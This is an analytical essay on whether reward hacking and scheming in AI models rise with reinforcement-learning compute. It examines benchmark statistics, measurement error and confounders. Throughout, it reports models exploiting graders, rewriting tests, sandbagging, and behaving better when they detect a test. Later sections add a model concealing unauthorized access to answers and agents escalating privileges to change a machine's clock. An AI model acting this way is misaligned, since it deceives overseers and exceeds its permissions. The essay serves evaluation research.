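Thaman has no measure of reinforcement-learning compute for the other companies' models and sorts them by training style instead. "RL-reasoning" models write out their reasoning, and their post-training consists mainly of extended reinforcement learning. "Production-aligned" models went through reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process aimed at safety and helpfulness. At all four companies, the models closer to the reasoning style have higher rates, which Thaman treats as further support.

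These labels rest on judgments about how the models were trained, which the companies have mostly kept private. Thaman places Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an exploit rate of 3.9%, toward the reasoning side and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a rate of 0%, on the production side. But Sonnet 4.5 probably had more reinforcement learning, given how quickly its use was growing in 2025. If so, ordering the models by compute would make this pair count against the hypothesis. In the Google pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its higher exploit rate could come from greater capability.

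### Can the percentages be right?

Some of the published rates don't fit the stated sample sizes. Thaman tested each model on 10 instances per family. If every instance included all six steps, each family had 60 observations, and one exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Each model also attempted 35 chains, in which it had to complete linked steps in order. Even if all 35 chains came from one family, one exploit would be 1.1% of 95 observations. But 15 of the family rates in the table are between 0.3% and 1.0%, so they can't simply be exploits divided by observations.

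The overall rates have the same problem. The paper's confidence intervals fit 275 observations per model (240 single steps plus 35 chains). Two exploits in 275 observations would give V3's interval of 0.1% to 2.6%. But the rate would then be 0.7%, not the reported 0.6%, and two exploits can't produce a nonzero rate in all four families.

The 6.5% baseline in the hardening experiment is also puzzling. Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 overall rates average only 4.6%. Including the harder variants would raise that average, but it would probably also lower the success rate, and the baseline's success rate of 83.2% is almost the same as the 83.1% average for the standard tasks.

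Weighting or smoothing might explain these numbers, but the paper doesn't describe any. Thaman plans to release the logs and analysis scripts, which should settle the question. For now, the broad groups are more reliable than the exact percentages. R1-Zero's interval fits 38 exploits in 275 observations, and the difference between 2 and 38 is too large to come from rounding. The difference between V3's 0.6% and GPT-4o's 0.9% is not informative, and Thaman also warns against interpreting gaps that small.

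Thaman reports that exploit rates jump when a chain reaches five steps, the first length at which the model can't check its work against the grader's criteria. Being unable to check could plausibly lead a model to cheat, but this result also needs caution. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so one exploit changes its rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

Thaman checked the detector by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. However, a sample of 50 could show no misses even if the true miss rate were about 6%, which is higher than the overall exploit rate of eight of the 13 models. The two models that scored zero could therefore have real exploit rates of a few percent.

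### Whether other tests give the same ranking

Thaman notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in 2025 that o3 hacked its rewards in tool-use tests and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed similar behavior in a preliminary evaluation. Both models also have clearly nonzero rates of reward hacking in Thaman's table. This agreement supports the view that the behavior is real, but two models are too few to check a ranking of models.

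Apollo Research's tests for in-context scheming rank o1 and o3 in the opposite order from Thaman's benchmark. In these tests, a goal the model gets from its prompt conflicts with what its overseers want, and the testers look for covert actions such as disabling oversight or altering data. *Scheming research*, Apollo's summary of its evaluations, reports that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1, whereas both have higher rates than o1 in Thaman's benchmark. Since o3 probably had about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1, the slope of misbehavior against compute between these two models is positive in Thaman's benchmark and negative in Apollo's tests.

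Claude Sonnet 4.5's results also varied with the kind of misbehavior tested. It had no detected exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, but Apollo Research found evidence that an early version deliberately underperformed on some tests, a behavior known as sandbagging.

Evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, differed in a similar way. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, software that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage, found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Both findings can be correct, because cheating on a coding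 test is a different behavior from working against human oversight.

Results for reasoning models can conflict even within one suite of tests. Çağatan and Zhao found that in Boat Race, with no stated goal, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and reached a hidden score of 48.42, far above its non-reasoning counterpart. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can earn reward by making dry tomatoes look watered, the reasoning model did worse than its counterpart. Its visible reward was about twice its hidden score, a sign of exploitation, while the counterpart's visible reward and hidden score were identical.

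Other well-known measures shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as Thaman's rates. ImpossibleBench gives models coding tests that no honest solution can pass, so any pass means the model cheated. But Thaman argues that this measures whether a model can fabricate a solution when none exists. The Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often models cheat when they could do the work honestly. OpenAI's PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model can do badly on PersonQA without exploiting a grader, for instance by guessing when a more cautious model would decline to answer.

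The system cards that developers publish with new models also include other measurements. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes. This figure measures awareness during training, so it isn't comparable with the rate at which a finished model cheats.

Comparisons also become unfair when testers tune their scenarios to particular models. Anthropic cautions that the scenarios it found while searching for rare failures often contain details tailored to the models its researchers were testing at the time. Another model may have a lower rate of misbehavior only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

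### Why a low rate can mislead

A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked how often a model said during alignment tests that it was probably in an alignment test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples over part of o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, although that training included no alignment tests. It stayed at zero on capability tests. The same researchers had previously found that this awareness changed how often the released o3 misbehaved.

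If reinforcement learning makes models better at recognizing tests, it affects how well the tests measure misbehavior as well as the misbehavior itself. A heavily trained model could have a lower measured rate of misbehavior while behaving no better in situations it does not treat as tests. Højmark and colleagues show a few hand-picked examples, including one in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between what a grader rewards and what a user wants as a test, and gives the user's preferred answer.

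Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior, though, because the model can guess wrongly what the test rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes tests in which models often reasoned about oversight and still took misaligned actions. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that models act about the same whether they believe they are in a test or in real use, and says that a concurrent paper from DeepMind and LASR found the same. But the essay also questions this result, because the automatic detectors used for such measurements proved unreliable. It recommends against reporting a single behavioral number on its own.

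Safety training can also sharply lower a measured rate of misbehavior without removing the underlying tendency. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released o3 model with a late checkpoint from its capabilities training, taken before any safety training. In one test, a model records measurements that exceed a limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. The share of runs with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% for the checkpoint to 0.7% for the released model. In another test, the model learns that a high quiz score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing its chance of deployment. The share of runs with misbehavior in that test rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

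Something other than a change in capabilities training caused most of the 94-point fall in log falsification. A plot of this test's results would therefore mainly reflect the last stages of o3's development. Reasoning about oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs. The researchers can't yet tell whether o3 learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

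Developers also repair problems during training. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), when a model starts hacking its rewards, a developer can fix the faulty grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data intended to overwrite the behavior. Each repair may be sensible, but many repairs together in effect select for a model that looks good on the developer's checks. Apollo Research worries that a dangerous tendency could appear midway through training and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint.

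Some misbehavior goes undetected. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that looked only for such rationales would miss the other 28%. More capable models may also hide their exploits. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

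Redwood Research, an AI-safety organization, argues that assessments of a model like Mythos Preview are likely to be least reliable when the model is misaligned. It points out that auditing exercises failed to catch a model of similar capability that researchers had set up as a test case. Such errors don't average out across models, because they could be largest for the models that misbehave most.

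A model can even score well because it is confused. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, an agent should accept being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

### The fall in visible misbehavior

When Apollo Research introduced its joint study with OpenAI in July 2026, it said that visible forms of misbehavior are dropping in frontier models. It gave no figures, so this is a judgment by experienced testers, not a measured trend. Apollo's summaries of its own evaluations fit this judgment fairly well. It reported low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage for GPT-5.4, similar to those of the two previous OpenAI models. METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against a decline. The decline may be limited to behaviors that developers already test for and train against.

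Measured misbehavior could fall across models from 2024 to 2026, while reinforcement-learning compute was growing, even if reinforcement learning made each model more inclined to cheat. This would happen if safety training suppressed the visible cheating faster. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the shorter account of the study, explains that scores alone can't resolve this because a reward-seeking model and a model that shares its developer's aims may both score highly on an alignment test. To distinguish them, the researchers changed what checkpoints of o3 believed about the grader and measured how much the checkpoints' behavior changed.

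## Fitting a trend to few and uncertain points

Thaman's benchmark gives misbehavior rates for 13 models, but outsiders know something about the reinforcement-learning compute of only four. The best-supported trend uses two of these, OpenAI's o1 and o3. Adding the other two makes the trend less certain, and even its sign can depend on a guess about o3's compute.

### The slope from o1 to o3

Thaman measured exploit rates of 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3, an increase by a factor of about 1.7. If o3 used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1, the slope is 5.0 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

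Thaman's confidence intervals fit 275 observations per model, made up of 240 single steps and 35 chains. With $n = 275$, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.068}{0.068\,n} + \frac{1 - 0.118}{0.118\,n}} \approx 0.28$$

The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 1.0 to 3.0. In percentage points, the increase is between 0.2 and 9.8.

The lower end of the interval is so close to 1, or "no change", that a single run can determine whether the interval includes it. If o1 had 19 exploits, the interval starts at 0.98 with 32 exploits for o3 and at 1.01 with 33. The published rate for o3, 11.8%, falls between the 11.6% and 12.0% that those two counts would give.

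The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats all 275 observations as independent. The six steps of a task instance appear to share the same generated data, so a model that finds a shortcut in one step may be more likely to find one in the next. If results within an instance have a correlation of 0.2, the 240 steps carry as much information as $240 / (1 + 5 \times 0.2) = 120$ independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.8–3.6. Comparing the two models instance by instance might narrow it again, but that requires the run logs.

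The slope also depends on the compute ratio and the tasks. If "an order of magnitude" meant anything from five to twenty times, the slope is between 3.8 and 7.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the harder variants of the tasks, where o1 scored 12.4% and o3 scored 19.6%, the slope is 7.2 points if the ratio is exactly ten.

One advantage of this pair is that the models may share a base. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If so, differences in pre-training can't explain the gap between o1 and o3, although other differences in post-training still could.

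Two points also can't test the fit, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points. A curve that multiplies the rate by 1.7 for each tenfold increase in compute fits just as well. For a model with a hundred times o3's compute, the line predicts a rate of 21.8% and the curve predicts 35.5%. For a model with a thousandth of o3's compute, the line predicts an impossible rate of −3.2%, so the line must fail at some amount of compute below o1's.

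### Adding the other models

The next candidates are o3-mini and o4-mini, with rates of 7.1% and 8.4%. Thaman describes GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 as a "monotonic gradient over five models", running from the most production-aligned to the most focused on reasoning. But the paper doesn't rank the four reasoning models by any separate measure, and the gradient doesn't order the models by compute.

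OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either mini model. A smaller model needs less compute for the same number of rollouts, but OpenAI may have trained the mini models on more rollouts. Even if we assume that o3 used more compute than o1, the four reasoning models could be ordered by compute in 12 ways, and only one matches the order of their exploit rates. If the mini models lie about a third and two-thirds of the way from o1 to o3 on the logarithmic axis, the fitted slope is 4.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. If both used a tenth of o1's compute, the slope falls to 1.8 points.

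DeepSeek-R1-Zero has a much better compute estimate, about $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. It probably used less compute than o3, so including it raises the left end of the fitted line and makes the slope shallower or even negative.

DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6%, pulls the fitted line in the opposite direction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 H800 chip-hours for all the model's post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours. If the chips did about as much arithmetic per hour in both cases, V3's reinforcement learning used at most a twentieth of R1-Zero's compute, or $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

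The table shows the fitted slope across the plausible range of o3's compute, with o1's compute always a tenth of o3's and V3's at its upper limit.

| Assumed compute of o3 (FLOP) | Slope with o1, o3 and R1-Zero | Slope with V3 added |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | +6.1 | +8.4 |
| $10^{23}$ | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| $10^{24}$ | −1.1 | +2.6 |
| $10^{25}$ | −1.1 | +1.6 |

With three models, the slope is positive only if o1 used less than about twice R1-Zero's compute. With four models, the slope is positive across the whole range of estimates for o1's compute, but this depends on including V3, the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model.

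The remaining nine models have no usable compute figure. They include all four Claude models, two of which had no detected exploits on the standard tasks. If o3 used $10^{24}$ FLOP and Claude Opus 4.5, a later release, used $10^{25}$, adding Opus 4.5 at 0% would lower the four-model slope from +2.6 to −0.1. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that guess is right, and the trend remains uncertain even if the fit leaves Opus 4.5 out.

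### How random error flattens a slope

Errors in the compute estimates also bias the slope. For example, four hypothetical models might have a misbehavior rate that rises by 5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher underestimates the compute of two of them by a factor of ten and overestimates the other two by the same factor.

| Model | True compute ($\log_{10}$ FLOP) | Estimated compute | Misbehavior rate |
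|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 21 | 4% |
| B | 22 | 23 | 4% |
| C | 24 | 23 | 14% |
| D | 24 | 25 | 14% |

A line through the estimated values rises by only 2.5 points per tenfold increase. The errors have spread the models out horizontally without changing their rates, so the same rise in misbehavior covers a longer stretch of the axis. In general,

$$b_{\text{observed}} = b_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

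where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true values of log compute and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the errors. In the example both are 1, so half the slope is lost. Random error in the misbehavior rates doesn't flatten the slope in this way. It only adds scatter.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, grades estimates by the width of their 90% intervals. The next table applies these grades to a set of models, 90% of which have true compute within a thousandfold range.

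| Grade | 90% interval | Share of the slope that survives | A true slope of 5.0 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 69% | 3.5 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 50% | 2.5 |

Estimates for closed models are "Speculative" at best. Epoch AI's grades were designed for total training compute and may overstate the certainty of reinforcement-learning estimates. Under its rules, a hardware estimate that assumes a utilization rate still counts as "Confident", because language-model training typically achieves 30–50%. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning achieved about 2.6%, so an estimate that assumed 30% would have been more than eleven times too high. The early estimate for R1-Zero was 65 times too high, outside even the "Speculative" interval.

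A researcher who knew the size of the errors could recover the true slope by dividing the observed slope by the fraction of it that survives the errors. The correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it removes the bias but does not make a weak result stronger.

### Errors that follow capability and time

The formula assumes that errors in the compute estimates are unrelated to everything else about the models. This assumption fails for closed models, because outsiders estimate their compute from other facts about them, and those facts are themselves linked to misbehavior.

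Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's total training compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. In its guide, Epoch AI warns that analyses of how benchmark scores depend on compute should exclude these estimates, because they are derived from the scores. Using them to study misbehavior creates the same problem if more capable models are better at finding exploits.

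Epoch AI finds that above $10^{24}$ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in total training compute. Suppose a researcher used a similar rule to estimate reinforcement-learning compute from GPQA Diamond scores. Four models that each used $10^{23}$ FLOP but scored 50%, 62%, 74% and 86% because of differences in data and distillation would get estimates spread over three orders of magnitude. If their exploit rates were 4%, 7%, 10% and 13% because more capable models find more shortcuts, the plot would show exploit rates rising 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, even though all four models used the same amount.

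Estimating compute from release dates causes a similar error. A researcher who assumes that reinforcement-learning compute grows tenfold every four months is really plotting misbehavior against release date. The trend then attributes to compute the effects of anything else that changed over the same months, including safety training. This can bias the slope in either direction. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about seven months apart, so the assumption would put them 1.75 orders of magnitude apart in compute. The exploit rate fell from 3.9% to 0% between the two models, which gives a slope of −2.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

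Prices mostly add information about model size. If one model costs five times as much to run as another, a researcher might infer that it has five times as many active parameters and place it 0.7 units further right on a log10 compute axis, even if the developer trained it on far fewer rollouts.

When errors in the compute estimates are random, the fitted slope is too shallow but tends to have the right sign. Errors tied to capability or dates can create a slope where none exists, or reverse a real one. Adding more models won't help if their compute is estimated the same way, because these errors don't cancel.

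### How many models a test needs

A standard formula gives the number of independent models needed to detect a correlation $r$ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real correlation of that size passes the usual 5% significance test:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\text{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

Suppose the true correlation between log compute and the misbehavior rate is 0.6, so that compute accounts for 36% of the variation in rates. With exact compute figures, the test needs about 20 models. If half the variance in the compute estimates is error, the observed correlation falls to $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.42$, and the test needs about 41 models.

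| True correlation | Models needed with exact compute | Models needed when half the variance is error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 96 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 22 |

Thaman tested 13 models, and only R1-Zero has a compute estimate based on published training details. For V3 we have only an upper limit, and for o1 and o3 we have only the ratio of their compute. With four models, an observed correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

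Six open models have nonzero estimates of RL compute based on published details: Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Evon-RL-Gen, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and MiniMax-M1. These estimates span three orders of magnitude and most are accurate to within a factor of five, so measurement error would flatten the slope only slightly. But if someone ran all six models on the same benchmark, a true correlation of 0.6 between compute and score would have only about a one-in-five chance of reaching significance. The observed correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true correlation.

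These counts also apply only if the models are independent. Two models from one developer usually share data, graders and safety methods, so the second adds less information than a model from another developer would. Thaman's 13 models come from only four developers.

### The models that developers disclose

Waiting for more disclosures would raise the number of models, but the disclosed ones aren't a random sample. Many are small research runs. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collected the training chip-hours of several open projects. DeepScaleR reports 3,800 chip-hours on A100s and Open-RS3 reports 96 on A40s, while R1-Zero took 101,000 on faster chips than either. Open-Reasoner-Zero doesn't report its training time for any model size, so the paper inferred chip-hours from the project's public training scripts.

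Even very open developers may not report the number needed for the plot. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, says that all post-training of its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days. That total includes supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. Readers can't work out the length of the final reinforcement-learning run from this total.

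Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, has the same gap. The guide describes fields for total training compute and fine-tuning compute, but none for reinforcement-learning compute.

The companies with the largest runs publish the least about them, and they probably also do the most safety training. A plot of models with disclosed compute would therefore mostly show how misbehavior changes with compute in small models with little safety training. Adding a hundred more such models would make the estimated slope precise, but it still might not apply to a frontier release. If developers also disclose compute more readily when a model behaves well, then a model's misbehavior affects whether it is in the sample, and the slope could be wrong even for models like those in the plot.

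Researchers who train their own models avoid this selection effect. *SimHack* (2026) includes 325 controlled reinforcement-learning runs, which took an estimated 9,000 A100 hours in total, less than a tenth of the chip-hours used for R1-Zero alone.

### Better ways to analyze the same data

A researcher can carry the whole range of each compute estimate through to the slope by drawing a possible value for every model, fitting the line, and repeating this many times. Denain and Wu used 50,000 such draws for their spending estimates, with one shared utilization value in each draw.

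For o1, o3 and R1-Zero, each draw should likewise set o1's compute to a tenth of o3's. If o3's compute is drawn uniformly on a log scale between $10^{22}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP and R1-Zero's is fixed at $10^{22}$, the slope is positive in 44% of draws. This percentage reflects the uncertainty better than any single line in the earlier table.

Rank tests only test whether models with more compute misbehave more, so they don't require exact compute estimates. V3 almost certainly used the least compute of the four models, and o1 used less than o3, but R1-Zero's position is uncertain. If it used less than o1, two of the six pairs of models contradict the hypothesis, and if it used more than o3, none do. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve. Reaching the usual 5%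 threshold requires at least five models.

Separate intercepts let each developer have its own baseline:

$$m_{ij} = a_j + b \log_{10} C_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ are the misbehavior rate and compute of model $i$ from developer $j$, and $a_j$ is that developer's baseline, so the slope $b$ depends only on differences between models from the same developer. This suits the available data because the tenfold compute ratio between o1 and o3 is enough, and their absolute compute isn't needed.

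Experimental evidence supports using separate baselines. *Countdown-Code* (2026) put models from different families through the same training and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a reward-hacking rate of 38% and Qwen3-8B with 17%. If a trend line were fitted without separate baselines, that gap would look like noise or, if the models' compute differed, like an effect of compute.

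This method gives a slope of 8.3 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute when applied to the DeepSeek and OpenAI pairs. If only a tenth of V3's post-training time went to reinforcement learning, the slope falls to 5.7. Both figures depend heavily on the DeepSeek pair, whose models also differ in supervised fine-tuning. Fitting two baselines and a slope to four data points leaves one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval around 8.3 runs from −24 to +40.

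Researchers should also specify their analysis in advance. They have to choose which models to include, whether to use the standard or harder tasks, where to place o3, and whether to fit percentage points or ratios. Those choices alone can move the slope from −1.1 to +8.4, so someone who made them after seeing the results could report either a falling or a rising trend from the same data.

These methods do not provide a compute figure for Claude or Gemini, make disclosed models representative, or remove the influence of capability from a score-based estimate. They also cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of other differences between models, such as capability. Çağatan and Zhao consider it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimization in frontier models because the training recipes are proprietary, so they trained smaller open models instead.

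### Whether a rough trend is better than none

Developers are scaling up reinforcement learning now, so a forecaster could object to waiting for 41 well-measured models. A rough trend would be useful if its errors were random, since even a flattened slope would show the likely direction and give a cautious estimate of the size. But with the present data, even the direction depends on the forecaster's choices. A forecaster who leaves out V3 and places o3 at $10^{24}$ FLOP predicts that misbehavior will fall as compute grows, while one who includes V3 predicts that it will rise.

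The comparison between o1 and o3 is a better basis for a forecast, provided the forecast includes the interval. Extending the trend through two more tenfold increases in compute gives an exploit rate of 12% to 31% for a later OpenAI model on the same tasks. That range leaves out uncertainty about the compute ratio and the shape of the trend, and it assumes that OpenAI doesn't change its graders or safety training. The Claude 4.5 models' exploit rates of zero are a reason to doubt that other developers' models would follow the same trend.

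Testing an existing model is better than extrapolating. Thaman reports costs of \$5 to \$50 per episode on frontier models, so 275 episodes would cost roughly \$1,400 to \$14,000. Estimating the difference between o1 and o3 to within 2 percentage points would take about 1,600 independent observations of each model, or \$8,000 to \$80,000 per model at the same prices. A developer or a government institute could afford this, and it would show whether the increase from o1 to o3 is real, with no need to estimate compute.

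## Whether a correlation would implicate reinforcement-learning compute

Suppose every developer published exact compute figures, and a plot of fifty models showed misbehavior rising steadily with reinforcement-learning compute. To conclude that the compute causes the misbehavior and will go on causing it, a researcher would need three further premises:

- No third factor, such as capability, produces the slope.
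- The amount of reinforcement learning matters, and not only what it rewards.
- The relation still holds for later models.

A clear slope could appear even if one of these premises were false, so each needs its own evidence.

### Capability and other third factors

Capability is the most obvious third factor, because a more capable model can find more shortcuts. But it appears to explain little in Thaman's results. Across the 13 models, the share of tasks a model solved has a correlation of only 0.26 with its exploit rate, so capability measured this way accounts for about 7% of the variation. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and had no detected exploits.

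But the correlation rises to 0.85 among the ten models left when R1-Zero and the two Claude 4.5 models are excluded. Excluding models after seeing their results is a poor basis for a conclusion. Cheating may also raise the success rate itself, because a copied answer can count as a solved task. Capability is still a serious candidate explanation for most of these models.

The comparison between o1 and o3 can't settle the matter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. Between the two models, reinforcement-learning compute probably rose by one order of magnitude, capability by 4.4 index points and the exploit rate by 5.0 percentage points. If compute and capability both affect cheating, then

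$$5.0 = b \times 1 + c \times 4.4$$

where $b$ is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute and $c$ the effect of one index point. Compute explains everything if $b$ is 5.0 and $c$ is zero. Capability explains everything if $b$ is zero and $c$ is 1.14. More compute could even reduce cheating, with a $b$ of −2 and a $c$ of about 1.6. One pair of models fits all of these equally well, although they lead to different forecasts. For a new model with o3's reinforcement-learning compute and five more index points from better pre-training, the compute explanation predicts an exploit rate of 11.8%. The capability explanation predicts 17.5%.

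Models also came to reason for longer as reinforcement learning grew. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes how agents turned an internal software repository into an unofficial message board during the cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its test environment and eventually join the board. Extra thinking during a test doesn't add to a model's training compute, but OpenAI gave o3 more of both than o1. Thaman ran the reasoning models on their providers' default settings, so some of the gap between o1 and o3 could come from longer thinking during the test. Giving both models the same token budget would help check this.

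Training with tools changed too. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. The company believes this training generalized and led agents to improvise their own channels when the tool was off. A model without such training might have been less likely to look for other agents, however much reinforcement learning it received.

Safety training, a third factor, usually has the opposite effect, lowering the measured rate of misbehavior while compute grows. Release date is a proxy for all of these changes, not a cause in itself.

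### Why statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem

The usual remedy is to add the third factor to the regression:

$$m = a + b \log_{10} C + c K$$

Here $m$ is the misbehavior rate, $C$ is compute and $K$ is capability. The regression now estimates $b$ from models that have similar capability but different amounts of compute. If the two are closely correlated, few such models exist. Adding a predictor with correlation $r$ to compute multiplies the standard error of $b$ by

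$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

provided the unexplained scatter stays the same. At a correlation of 0.95, this factor is 3.2.

Suppose a researcher has 40 models whose compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and their misbehavior rates scatter around the regression line by 4 percentage points. Without capability in the regression, an estimated slope of 3 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute has a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.2. With capability included, the interval is about −1 to 7. The researcher would need about 410 models to regain the original precision.

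Even small errors in the compute figures then cause a second problem, because the regression coefficient for the better-measured predictor will include part of the other's effect. Suppose each order of magnitude of compute adds 5 points and capability has no effect of its own. Suppose also that testers measure capability exactly, on a scale where it varies as much as log compute does.

| Share of variance in compute estimates that is error | Slope for compute | Slope for capability |
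|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In the last row, a researcher would conclude that capability drives misbehavior and compute hardly matters, when the reverse is true. Collecting more models wouldn't correct this error.

Whether to adjust for capability depends on the question. If more reinforcement learning makes a model a better programmer, and better programmers find more exploits, then the training did cause those exploits, and adjusting for capability removes that part of its effect. An analyst should keep that part when forecasting what will happen if a developer scales up a run, but remove it when asking whether reinforcement learning is riskier than reaching the same ability through pre-training.

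### Tasks beyond a model's ability

A regression with one term for capability also assumes that capability either raises or lowers misbehavior, when it probably does both. A model needs some ability to find an exploit, but a model that can do the task honestly has less to gain from using one.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia chips. A kernel earned a reward if its output matched that of a reference program, and a larger reward if it ran faster. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often hacked this reward, for instance by copying the reference program. Baronio and colleagues say that hacking typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model.

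Their explanation follows from how the algorithm compares attempts within a group. In a simplified version with scores of 0 and 1, suppose a weaker model makes 16 attempts and the only one to pass is a hack. The mean score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the hack gets a value of +3.9. If a stronger model produced the same hack but also passed honestly on eight other attempts, the hack would get only +0.9. With the same grader and number of attempts, the algorithm therefore pushes the weaker model toward the hack more than four times as strongly.

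The team responded by switching to QwQ-32B, a more capable model, but some hacking remained. On tasks that required merging several operations into one kernel, the model merged the simple ones and used an existing library for the ones worth speeding up. The team then gave zero to any answer that used the library's functions. The two models differ in size and earlier training, so the switch doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

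Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, changed the tasks and the rewards directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems and let the models rewrite the tests that graded their work. Both models first rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. The models then switched to solving the problems honestly for a while. Because they solved few, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that always passed.

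On easier problems, Phi never went back to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct attempts could count toward each update, lowering the limit in steps from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models. This is good evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions drives hacking in small models with an easy exploit available. It is less certain that this matters as much in frontier models, whose graders are better protected.

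OpenAI's incident report offers similar evidence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

If the gap between a task and a model's ability matters this much, a correlation between compute and misbehavior could reflect task difficulty. Developers choose harder problems as their models improve, and the largest runs may contain the most problems that a model can't yet solve. Misbehavior would then rise with compute across models, even if using the same compute on manageable tasks would not have raised it.

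### The amount of training and what it rewards

The strongest evidence that the amount of training matters comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs. The company searched the written reasoning of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack and found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced them. The models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

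Some cases went further. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored, and used it to copy the original code into its answer. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser ran with administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed its clock. Both agents earned a positive reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior behind the incident.

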